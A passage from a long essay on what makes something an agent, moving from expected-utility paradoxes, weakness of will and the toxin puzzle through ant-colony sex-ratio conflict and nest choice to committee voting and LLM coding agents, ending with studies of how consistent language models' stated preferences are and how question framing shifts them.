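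- Ordering: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, then some mixture of *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*.
- Independence: if the agent prefers *L* to *M*, it also prefers a chance *p* of *L* to the same chance of *M*, when both come with the same chance 1 − *p* of *N*.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if it gave every prize a utility, multiplied each utility by the prize's probability and picked the lottery with the highest total.

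The French economist Maurice Allais challenged the independence axiom in 1953. Suppose a sponsor of the marathon holds a draw with 100 tickets, and Ruth will receive one at random. She first chooses between gambles A and B, then separately between C and D. The prizes are in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
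| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Like many people, Ruth picks A over B, because A makes her a millionaire for certain. She also picks D over C, because a 10 per cent chance of five million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of one million. If she maximises expected utility, her choice of A means that

*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives

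0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0)

Her choice of D means that

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides gives

0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1)

The two results contradict each other, so no assignment of utilities to the three prizes can fit both choices, however much or little Ruth dislikes risk. The table shows why. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble she picks, so by the independence axiom they shouldn't affect her choice. On tickets 1 to 11, A is the same as C and B is the same as D.

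The pattern is common. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller, imaginary prizes, and 61 per cent chose as Ruth did.

Both of Ruth's choices are intentional. She wanted to be certain of a fortune and believed that A would make her certain, and this desire and belief together form what Davidson called a primary reason. She can explain her choice of D as well. So a person's choices can all be intentional and still not fit any expected-utility function. The reverse is also possible, since a worm that swings its head evenly between two foods fits a utility function without having any reasons.

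Ruth's two choices don't form a cycle, so a utility function could still rank the four gambles as wholes. She violates only the stricter requirement that a gamble's value be the average of the utilities of its prizes.

It is less clear that she has made a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage chose as Ruth did when he first saw Allais's problem. He then wrote out a table like this one, decided he had been wrong and changed his answer. But Ruth could reply that winning nothing with B is worse than winning nothing with D, because with B she would know she had given up a certain million. If that disappointment is part of the outcome, her choices don't conflict. The reply is plausible here, though redescribing the outcomes weakens the test, as it did with the worm's odours.

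### Running against her better judgement

One evening in April, Ruth is due to run twenty kilometres under her training plan, but her shin aches. She judges that, all things considered, it would be better to rest. She goes out anyway, because she can't bear to leave a gap in the diary.

Philosophers call this weakness of will or incontinence. A person can show it by choosing duty over pleasure, although people usually picture the reverse. Davidson describes getting into bed after a hard day and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that one missed night won't matter and that getting up would spoil his rest. But he feels too strongly that he ought to brush them, and he wearily gets up.

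It is surprisingly hard to explain how people can intentionally act against their better judgement. Davidson found it plausible that they sometimes do, but he also found two other claims plausible that together seem to rule this out. The first is that if someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more, if she does either intentionally. The second is that if she judges it better to do one thing than another, she wants to do it more.

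Davidson answered that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent considers best. He also distinguished two judgements. Ruth judges that resting is better in the light of all her reasons, but she never goes on to judge, without qualification, that resting is better. Only the unqualified judgement has to match what she does. This removes the contradiction and fits his causal theory. But it seems possible for Ruth to think simply "I should rest", with nothing left to conclude, and still go out of the door, in which case Davidson's distinction doesn't remove the contradiction.

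An economist who infers preferences from choices can't describe the problem using only one evening's choice. Ruth ran, so the economist concludes that she preferred to run. A conflict would appear only across several choices, for example if she had paid a friend that morning to hide her shoes.

Richard Holton described a different kind of lapse. In January, Ruth expects that on cold mornings she will want to stay in bed, and may even persuade herself that this is sensible. So she forms what Holton calls a resolution, an intention to keep to her original intention when that happens. If she later changes her mind, she isn't acting against her judgement at that moment, but she has still given in to the temptation she had resolved to resist.

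### A million dollars for an intention

If plans are useful because people stick to them, should a rational person ever carry out a plan when there is nothing left to gain by it? *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) isolates this question with an invented case. An eccentric billionaire shows Ruth a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if a perfectly reliable brain scanner finds that, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to be paid, and the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink.

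Suppose she would pay 10,000 dollars to avoid the illness. Then these are her results in dollars:

| | She drinks | She doesn't drink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She intends to at midnight | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| She doesn't intend to | −10,000 | 0 |

By the afternoon the scan is over, and whichever row she is in, she is 10,000 dollars better off if she leaves the vial alone. She can see this in advance, but if she expects to leave it alone, she doesn't intend to drink it, and so she gets nothing. She also can't form the intention now and plan to drop it after midnight, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis, or hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink.

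Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as evidence limits what we can believe. The money gives Ruth a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to actually drink it. If an intention were only a command she gave herself, she could give the command at the set time and collect the money.

David Gauthier thought that Ruth should drink the toxin. In his view, carrying out a plan is rational if adopting it and carrying it out leaves a person better off than never having adopted it. Someone who reasons this way can sincerely intend to drink, and ends up 990,000 dollars ahead of someone who reasons as Kavka describes. The weakness of this position is that by the afternoon the money is already in the bank, and Ruth would gain nothing by making herself ill.

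Bratman looked for a rule that would support ordinary plans without requiring anyone to drink the toxin. He suggested asking whether the agent would regret, at the end of the plan, having abandoned it. If Ruth stays in bed on cold mornings, she will regret it in May, so she should get up. If she doesn't drink the toxin, she will be glad the next day, so she has no reason to drink it. Most people would say the same about both cases. The rule also means that she can't win the million, because she knows at midnight that she won't drink.

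In later work Bratman appealed to self-governance. He argued that people generally want to act from a standpoint of their own, and that a person who keeps dropping plans has no stable standpoint to act from. That would give Ruth some reason to stay with the coastal marathon even though the hilly one is just as good. Tenenbaum, Julia Nefsky and Luca Ferrero are sceptical about some of these requirements. If Ruth switches races before paying for anything, it is hard to say what she has done wrong.

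In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but the course it identified was irrational. The problem is probably the search for a single best course, since the plan and the act are separate things to assess. Gauthier assesses the plan as a whole, while Kavka assesses each act when its time comes. The two assessments usually agree, as they do when Ruth still wants to run her planned marathon on race day.

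### From marathon runners back to spiders

Ruth plans, gives reasons and knows what she is doing, but it is possible to act with far fewer abilities. Frankfurt gave the example of a spider, which moves its legs when it walks. Its legs might move in the same way if someone pulled on strings tied to them. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* sets out his reasoning that these two cases differ in the same way as acting and merely moving do in people. If so, the difference can't depend on abilities that spiders lack.

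Pacherie raises this objection against the whole tradition that takes human intentional action as its model. Unlike Ruth, a spider has no plan, perhaps no beliefs, and certainly no answer to "Why?". We can use an account based on human action to identify these differences, but it doesn't explain why the spider is still doing something when it walks. Pacherie proposes looking at simpler behaviour directly and asking what minimal conditions it must meet to count as agency.

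As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a defender of the causal theory can answer that the theory was always meant to explain only one important kind of agency. The theory is then compatible with simpler kinds, including the self-maintaining agency that Barandiaran and colleagues find in bacteria. That answer is fair, but accepting it means giving up the older aim of explaining action in general through intentional action.

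Some philosophers think that even human beings do a lot without mentally representing it. Ruth doesn't think about where to put each foot on a rough path, and her skill in responding to the ground seems to need no beliefs about individual stones. Defenders of the causal theory reply that such skills serve a goal she does have in mind, since she uses them on that path only because she decided to run there. Their opponents have the most trouble explaining her plan to run in May, because it concerns a race that doesn't exist yet.

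Ruth is also an intelligent agent, as her change of route after the flood shows. And she is a living organism that rebuilds her muscles from what she eats. But her intentions don't have to serve her body. She could run on her aching shin until the bone cracked, and people on hunger strike refuse the food they need to live. They act intentionally and for reasons they can state, but against the self-maintenance that makes an organism an agent.

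## An ant colony: organisms and groups treated as if they maximised

A worker ant may die defending her nest, and in most species she never mates. Biologists explain her behaviour with the organism-as-agent heuristic. They work out what she would do if she were trying to maximise something, then check whether ants do it. They don't expect her to have reasons, unlike people on hunger strike, who can explain why they are refusing food.

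### Grafen's analogy

Since the 1970s, many biologists have assumed that natural selection leads organisms to act as if they were more or less maximising their fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring they have in a lifetime. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, tries to justify this assumption by linking it mathematically to genetics. His analogy has four parts, which match the parts of a shopper's problem:

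| Part | Shopper | Worker ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | The person choosing | The organism |
| Instrument (what the agent controls) | The bundle she buys | A trait, such as how she divides food among larvae |
| Feasible set | Every bundle she can afford | Every form of the trait that could develop |
| Objective function | Utility | Fitness |

The predicted optimum depends on which forms of the trait a biologist includes in the feasible set. If the set includes forms that no ant could develop, selection may be unable to reach that optimum.

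Grafen connected the two columns by proving, for example, that if every organism in a population is already at its optimum, selection has no differences to act on and no feasible alternative would spread. But selection doesn't always take a population to the optimum. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) mentions the case where the fittest individuals carry two different versions of a gene. In places with malaria, for instance, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none, while people with two copies become seriously ill. Suppose the fitnesses are 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0 with two. Selection then stops changing the gene's frequency once it reaches one in eleven. At that point, only about 17 per cent of people have one copy, the fittest combination, and most of the rest have none.

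Partly because of such cases, Okasha concludes that no theorem shows that selection maximises fitness in general, so biologists need evidence to tell how close a given trait comes to its optimum. Gardner objects that the mathematics is valuable mainly for identifying the agent and its goal, even if no organism ever fully achieves that goal.

### Inclusive fitness

In 1964, William Hamilton resolved the puzzle of how a worker ant with no offspring could be maximising her fitness. He changed the objective function to inclusive fitness, which counts the effects of an organism's behaviour on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, with each relative's gains or losses multiplied by its relatedness to the organism. Relatedness is, roughly, the chance that the relative shares a given gene with the organism because of their common ancestry. To avoid counting the same offspring twice, the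 measure leaves out any offspring that the organism has only because others helped it.

Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own to help her sister raise three extra chicks. If *c* is the cost to the bird, *b* is the benefit to her sister and *r* is their relatedness, the effect on her inclusive fitness is

*rb* − *c* = ½ × 3 − 1 = ½

The result is positive, so selection favours helping. Gardner explains that when relatives affect one another, the individual organism is still the agent, but its goal is to maximise its inclusive fitness.

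Relatedness in ants is unusual because females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. A male therefore has one set of genes, so all his sperm are identical. If a queen mates once, her daughters all receive the same genes from their father and share, on average, half of what they receive from their mother. Two sisters are related by ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. A brother has no father, so a worker shares with him only half of the genes she got from her mother, and her relatedness to him is ½ × ½ = ¼.

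This high relatedness between sisters does not explain why ant workers are female, although biologists once thought it did. A worker would pass on more of her genes by raising a sister (¾) than a daughter (½). But she also has to raise brothers (¼), and *The disposable male* explains that this brings the average down to ½, the same as for her own offspring. A more recent explanation is that helpers come from whichever sex cared for the young before the species became social, which in the ancestors of ants was the females. Early termite helpers probably had to defend the nest as well, which neither sex was better prepared to do, and most termite species have helpers of both sexes.

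### Three to one or one to one

The same numbers imply a conflict within the colony. Workers feed the larvae that will become males and young queens and leave to breed. Suppose that a male and a young queen need the same amount of food, and that the population produces *x* young queens for every male. If each young queen mates once, a male mates *x* times on average, so he contributes *x* times as much to the next generation as a young queen. To a worker whose mother mated once, a sister is worth ¾ and a brother is worth ¼ × *x*. At equal numbers, a sister is worth three times as much as a brother, so the worker does better by raising more sisters. As males become scarcer, each one becomes more valuable, and a brother is worth as much as a sister when *x* = 3. The workers' best division of food is therefore three parts for females to one for males.

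The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so the two are worth the same to her when *x* = 1, and her best division is one to one.

If she mates with more males, her daughters become less closely related to one another and the conflict shrinks. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* gives a formula for the workers' ideal share of investment in females when the queen has mated *k* times:

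(2 + *k*) / (2(1 + *k*))

The workers' ideal share of reproductive investment in females is 75 per cent if the queen mates once, 67 per cent if she mates twice and 55 per cent if she mates ten times. The queen's ideal stays at 50 per cent.

Jacobus Boomsma and Grafen used this to predict differences between colonies of the same species. Suppose the queen has mated once in five of every seven colonies and twice in the other two, and the population produces 2.5 young queens for each male. A brother is then worth 2.5 × ¼ = 0.625 to any worker. A sister is worth 0.75 in a colony whose queen mated once, but only 0.5 in a colony whose queen mated twice. If workers are in control, colonies whose queen mated once should raise only young queens, and the others should raise only males. If all seven colonies are equally productive, this gives the assumed ratio of 2.5 young queens for each male.

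### What colonies do

In 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare tested their account of the conflict between queen and workers on ants that capture workers of other species to raise their own young. The captives are unrelated to the larvae, so they gain nothing by favouring females. These species invested about equally in males and females, as expected if the queen's interests prevail, whereas ordinary species with a single queen invested much more in females.

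Later field studies found many colonies that specialised in one sex, and *Why put all your eggs in one basket?* reports that the pattern generally matches the prediction. The main evidence is a 2008 meta-analysis by Joël Meunier and colleagues, in which differences in relatedness explained about a fifth of the variation between colonies. That is a good result for a prediction based on little more than fractions of shared genes, but most of the variation has other causes. *A heritable component in sex ratio and caste determination* reports that workers in many species seem able to influence the sex ratio by killing male larvae or by affecting whether female larvae become queens. In other species, the ratio is a compromise between the queen's interests and the workers'.

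Relatedness has been less successful at explaining who lays the eggs that become males. Workers in many species can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If the queen has mated once, a worker is more closely related to another worker's son (⅜) than to the queen's son (¼), so she should tolerate other workers' eggs. If the queen has mated more than twice, the order reverses, and she should eat them. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* compared 50 species and found no significant association between relatedness and the proportion of males that workers produced, and the trend ran slightly against the prediction. In most species the queen laid most of the eggs that became males, whatever the family structure. This may be because a worker who lays eggs does less work for the colony, a loss that could outweigh the small differences in relatedness.

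### One agent or several?

If workers do best at three to one and the queen at one to one, we can't say which ratio is best for the colony without deciding whose interests count. This is why Okasha requires an agent to have unity of purpose.

In Carroll's interview *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, Okasha contrasts a herd of buffalo with a honeybee colony. The herd is basically a number of buffalo living together, and its properties, such as total weight, follow directly from theirs. The bees divide up breeding, foraging and defence in a way that benefits the whole colony. But division of labour doesn't guarantee a shared goal. As Wilson notes, Okasha uses stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* to show how members' selfish interests can undermine unity. Many more of their female larvae develop into queens than the colony needs, because a larva gains more by becoming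 a queen than a worker. The workers kill most of the surplus queens. Okasha concludes that we should treat a group as an agent only if it is integrated enough to resemble an organism.

Wilson's example is the red fire ant. Workers that carry one version of the gene *Gp-9* kill queens that lack that version, probably recognising them by smell. A biologist could say that the gene's goal is to eliminate its rival, or that the worker's goal is to kill those queens. Wilson doubts that we need to treat the gene as the agent merely because we can. He thinks we should treat genes or groups as agents only when treating the organism as the agent doesn't work.

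Gardner uses a different test, under which a group can count as a fitness-maximising agent only if selection between its members is absent or negligible, as in a group of genetically identical individuals. An ordinary ant colony fails this test because its members are not genetically identical and can compete over reproduction.

Gardner and Okasha disagree about how to describe a group that passes the test. Biologists have long distinguished a fast herd of deer from a herd of fast deer. Okasha holds that even if the deer were genetically identical, each one's speed would be an adaptation of the individual unless it had some social function. Gardner answers that for identical deer the best speed for the individual is also the best for the herd, so the two descriptions make the same prediction and are equally valid. He says the same of a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium, which we can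 treat as maximising its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection.

Gardner's answer follows from his view that the agent concept is a tool for making predictions. He says evolutionary biologists mostly try to explain variation and rarely try to decide whether a trait is an adaptation. He adds that people find hard logical problems much easier when they think in terms of agents and goals. The research on sex ratios supports him. It is much easier to ask what a worker would "want" than to track the frequencies of all the genes involved, and biologists later found the differences between colonies that the answer predicted.

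But Okasha has a good reply based on the same research. Treating the worker as the agent predicts a ratio of three to one, while treating the queen as the agent predicts one to one, so biologists must settle which is the agent before they can make a prediction. Gardner's own test for groups is also close to unity of purpose, because selection between members gives them separate goals. Gardner is right that little depends on the choice of agent when the members' interests coincide, since the prediction is the same either way. But when their interests conflict, a biologist who treats the colony as one agent will look for an optimum that doesn't exist.

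### The best forager can choose in a circle

An agent that maximises fitness can have inconsistent preferences, even though it always ranks higher fitness above lower. This happens in a model of an animal surviving the winter, which Houston published with John McNamara and Mark Steer in 2007, because the animal's best choice depends on its energy reserves. In 2014 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston found another case that does not require the animal's condition to change.

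Huneman and Martens give a simplified version with three foods:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Energy per unit of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

A and C disappear almost immediately, so the forager must take them at once or lose them. B stays if it is there at the start, and any food missing at the start never appears. The forager has 20 units of time and should get as much energy as it can.

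If only A and B are available, the forager should take B, because four helpings of B provide 32 units of energy and A provides only 20. If only B and C are available, it should eat C first and then B twice, for a total of 34. If only A and C are available, it should take A, because C provides 18 and leaves nothing to eat afterwards. The best forager therefore chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. If all three are available, it should start with C, so adding B also reverses its choice between A and C.

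The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News, in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that this was unsurprising because there are more than three options. The forager is choosing between whole meals. C followed by two helpings of B is worth 34, four helpings of B are worth 32, A alone is worth 20 and C alone is worth 18, which is a consistent ranking. Huneman and Martens likewise argue that many apparent violations disappear when we redescribe the options.

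Unlike with the worm's odours, we have an independent reason to redescribe the options here, because we know what the forager is maximising and C leads to a different amount of energy when B is available. A field biologist who recorded only the first food taken would see a cycle and might conclude that the animal was choosing badly. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty adds that animals in nature often meet foods one at a time, so they have to decide whether to eat this one or keep looking. An experiment that offers several foods at once may therefore test them on a problem they rarely face.

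When risk is involved, the fittest behaviour can also fail the usual tests of consistency. Huneman and Martens discuss an argument by Okasha that depends on whether members of a population share the same luck. To adapt his example, suppose one way of foraging always produces five surviving offspring, while a riskier way produces ten or one with equal probability, an average of 5.5. If the risk comes from predators that catch some individuals and miss others, a large population of risk-takers will grow about 5.5-fold each generation, and selection will favour them. If it comes from the weather, all the risk-takers do well or badly together. After one good year and one bad one, a risk-taker has 10 × 1 = 10 descendants and a cautious forager has 5 × 5 = 25, so selection favours caution. Each individual faces the same probabilities in both cases, so an economist who knew only those probabilities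 would think a well-adapted animal was inconsistent for taking the gamble in one case and refusing it in the other.

### A choice of nests

Ants in a colony may conflict over breeding, but they all need somewhere to live. Acorn ants of the genus *Temnothorax* form colonies small enough to fit inside a nutshell. If something destroys their nest, scouts look for another. Once enough scouts gather at one site, they start carrying their nestmates there.

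Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tested whether ant colonies choose nests consistently. They offered 26 colonies two artificial nests. Nest A was dark inside, which the ants like, but had a large entrance that was hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was bright inside. The colonies split about equally between them. The researchers then added a decoy, such as a nest that resembled B but was even brighter. This decoy was worse than B, but its entrance was easier to defend than A's. Similar decoys lead honeybees, hummingbirds and people to favour the option that the decoy resembles, but they did not change the ant colonies' preferences.

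A finding of no effect in 26 colonies could mean that the decoys were too weak. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, made that explanation less likely by giving the same problem to colonies and to single ants. The single ants changed their preference between the two main nests depending on which decoy they had met, while the colonies chose consistently. This is the reverse of Condorcet's paradox, in which individuals with consistent preferences can produce an inconsistent group choice.

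The likely explanation is that scouts seldom compare nests, so a decoy has few comparisons to distort. A scout usually visits only one nest and is more likely to recruit others if it is good. Suppose ten scouts find a good nest and ten find a poor one, and that an ant accepts the good nest with probability 0.6 and the poor one with probability 0.3. On average, six ants will start recruiting to the good nest and three to the poor one. If each brings one more ant, which follows the same rule, the good nest will have 9.6 supporters and the poor one 3.9. The gap widens with each round, although no ant has seen both nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* cites a model of this kind that reproduces how real colonies choose.

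Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested this explanation by timing the ants' decisions. If a chooser compares the options directly, a decision should take longer with two nests than with one. If each option independently gathers support until one has enough, a decision should take less time with two nests, because it is made as soon as either nest has enough support. Single ants took longer with two nests, and colonies took less time. With one good nest and one poor one, single ants chose the poor nest about as often as colonies did (16 and 18 per cent of the time). But in an earlier experiment with four good nests and four poor ones, single ants chose almost at random while colonies still chose well.

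Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that a worker rarely has to choose a home by herself, so isolating her may make her look less competent than she is. Colonies don't always do better than single ants. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* mentions a test in which colonies did better when the options were hard to tell apart but worse when they were easy to tell apart. Recruitment could explain this, because it can amplify an early mistake as well as an early success.

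The colonies' preferences also change with experience. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* reports an experiment in which 26 colonies had to choose between nests that differed only in the size of their entrances. Before this, 10 of the colonies preferred a nest with a small entrance to a darker one, and afterwards 17 did. They seem to have given more weight to the feature that had recently helped them tell nests apart. A colony's utility function would therefore have to depend on the colony's history.

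### A committee that contradicts itself

Human groups that vote can contradict themselves in their answers to linked questions as well as in their rankings. Suppose three people who run a small charity have to decide whether to move to a new office. They agree that they should move if and only if the present building is unsafe and they can afford to leave.

| | Is the building unsafe? | Can we afford to move? | Should we move? |
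| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carlo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's answers are consistent. The committee believes that the building is unsafe and that it can afford to move, yet it concludes that it shouldn't move.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to linked questions like these if it accepts any consistent views the members may have, gives every member equal influence, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

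The usual solution is to stop settling each question separately. The committee could vote on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third. It would then move, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If it instead voted only on whether to move, it would stay, but it couldn't defend that decision using the majority views about safety and cost. Or the members could take a trial vote, notice the contradiction and discuss which answer to change.

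In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group agent, like any other agent, needs states that represent the world, states that motivate it to change the world, and the ability to act on both. These states must also fit together reasonably well over time. A group can't ensure this by adding up its members' opinions one question at a time, so it needs a way to notice and correct contradictions in its collective views. List and Pettit count a group that has this as a real intentional agent, even though it consists only of its members and what they do. Such a group may hold a view that most of its members reject.

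This conclusion is persuasive if beliefs and desires are whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour. Someone who thinks beliefs require a conscious mind would say the committee has only a policy. A practical difficulty is that members can manipulate the procedure. If the committee deduces its decision from the first two answers, Beth can prevent the move by saying the building is safe, although she thinks it isn't. The committee's answers would be consistent but no longer reflect what its members believe about the building.

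### The colony under the four concepts

The colony is an intelligent agent. It finds a new home when it loses the old one, and its choice depends on what its scouts find.

The colony is also a rational agent in its choice of nests, as far as anyone has tested, if we allow its utility function to change with experience. A colony can be rational in this sense even if its members have different goals. If the queen and the workers always ended up raising two females for every male, an economist could find a utility function for the colony that fitted this ratio, even though the ratio is best for neither the queen nor the workers.

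It is more doubtful whether the colony is an intentional agent. The number of ants at a nest tends to reflect how good the nest is and determines whether the colony moves there, so it does a little of what a belief does. But the colony doesn't have to reconcile several linked judgements as the committee does, and these experiments don't test whether it can use new information about the consequences of moving. In a test like the rat's, scouts would find a good nest, the colony would learn somewhere else that nests of that kind flood, and experimenters would check whether it then avoided the first nest without inspecting it again. Dennett could say that the colony wants a dark home with a small door, since this predicts its choices, but a realist would need better evidence to say so.

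The colony has a strong claim to be an agent in the sense that applies to organisms. The queen lays the eggs that become workers, and the workers feed the queen, raise the young and maintain the nest. Each side would die out without the other. Colonies also do well on Bourrat and Barron's relocation test, although conflicts over reproduction make them less unified than most animals. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024) that some groups can meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency without being alive in their own right, because their living members keep them going. On this view, the charity's committee might qualify if it set its own rules and worked to keep itself going. It would still depend on members who feed themselves at home and on other people to produce their replacements.

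## A language model acting through tools: one disputed system under four concepts

Some computer systems now carry out whole jobs with nobody directing the individual steps. Suppose Lina runs a bicycle-hire shop, and her monthly report has started to count some rentals twice. She describes the problem to an AI coding agent, gives it access to the folder that holds the report program, and asks it to fix the fault. Lina's problem is small for such an agent. In late 2026, the best ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

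The agent has two parts, a large language model and an ordinary program. The model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Its developers first trained it to predict very large amounts of text, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. The program passes text to the model, detects requests to use tools, and carries them out. The tools open files, run commands and search the web.

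### Once round the loop

The surrounding program first sends Lina's request and a list of tools to the model. The model outputs a request to open the file containing the report's code. The program opens the file and adds its contents to the text, which completes one round.

The model then receives everything so far, including its own request. It writes that late returns seem to appear in two tables, and it requests a run of the report on last month's records. The report shows 412 rentals, but the till recorded 398. A few rounds later the agent changes three lines of code, runs the report again, gets 398 and writes Lina a short explanation. If the total had still been wrong, the agent could have undone the change and looked elsewhere.

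The model's weights, the billions of numbers that its training adjusted, stay the same throughout. What the agent has found out about Lina's files is in the growing text, which the surrounding program stores. Whether the model has a memory depends on where we draw its boundary, as with the thermostat and the boiler's switch. Lina deals with the model and the program together, so it makes sense to treat them as one agent.

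### Sensing and responding

Lina's agent easily qualifies as an intelligent agent, because the result of each command affects what it does next. It also has a good claim to pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which asks whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose that on Lina's computer, the usual command for saving a file puts it in the wrong folder. The agent gets the old total again, finds the misplaced file and starts saving files another way. Kenton and colleagues generally didn't count frozen networks as agents, but this one can adapt without any change to its weights, because it receives the effects of its actions as text.

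Because the criteria for being an agent are so easy to meet, people in AI apply the word to very different things. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* compares two papers on "agents" from the same conference. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while the other trains programs to play games such as hide-and-seek. Companies also define the word differently. Anthropic uses it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. LangChain, a software company, uses it for any system in which a language model decides an application's control flow, meaning which step comes next. A program that used a model only to sort emails into "refund" and "repair" and then followed a fixed script would be an agent by LangChain's definition but probably not by Anthropic's.

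The same paper proposes that an agent must, at minimum, make lasting, measurable changes to its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Lina's agent meets the first two requirements. It meets the third during a task, but between tasks it does so only if the surrounding program saves its notes. A basic chatbot does not qualify, and neither does a thermostat, which plans nothing. These requirements would make the word "agent" more informative, but they would also exclude simple reflex programs that textbooks have called agents for about thirty years.

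### A utility function for a language model

Fixing one report involves too few choices to show whether the agent is consistent, so researchers have put thousands of choices to the language models on which such agents run. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and required them to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then tried to fit the answers with this formula:

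P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility from one occasion to the next, and Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models' preferences formed cycles in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of them, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its prizes' utilities, the requirement that Ruth's choices between lottery tickets violated. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from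 a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Language models also do well on the test that Katzen and colleagues gave to worms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, divided budgets between two goods in choices about risk, time, other people's interests and food. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. The test used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which made it easier than some other versions. Another study found that the model obeyed GARP much less often when its instructions gave it a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert.

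### Does the wording decide the answer?

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The model favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral point, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when it had one.

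This makes the ranking look much less like a settled preference, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. A model that was indifferent between equal numbers of lives might break ties in a regular way if forced to choose, but it should still prefer saving ten people to saving one. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that the model might deny any such preference if asked outright. An economist can't say which answer is the real one, because adding a neutral option changes the set of choices.

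Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

Mazeika and colleagues' method partly hides such effects. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time when the outcomes are presented in both orders, so the method records it as indifferent between them even though its answers don't depend on them.

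Training can make a model less sensitive to the order of options without making its judgement steadier in other ways. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed a model's verdict on 14.3 per cent of difficult moral dilemmas. After the researchers trained it to argue about morality using its own scores as rewards, the figure fell to 6.6 per cent. But the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing of a situation rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent.

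Negating a question can also change whether a language model endorses an action. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) found that small models endorsed a proposed action 24 per cent of the time when the question was affirmative, and up to 100 per cent of the time when it was negated. Human readers confirmed the instability but found that simple agree-or-disagree scoring exaggerated it. Commercial models were mostly more stable, though their answers also shifted substantially.

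### One ranking or several?

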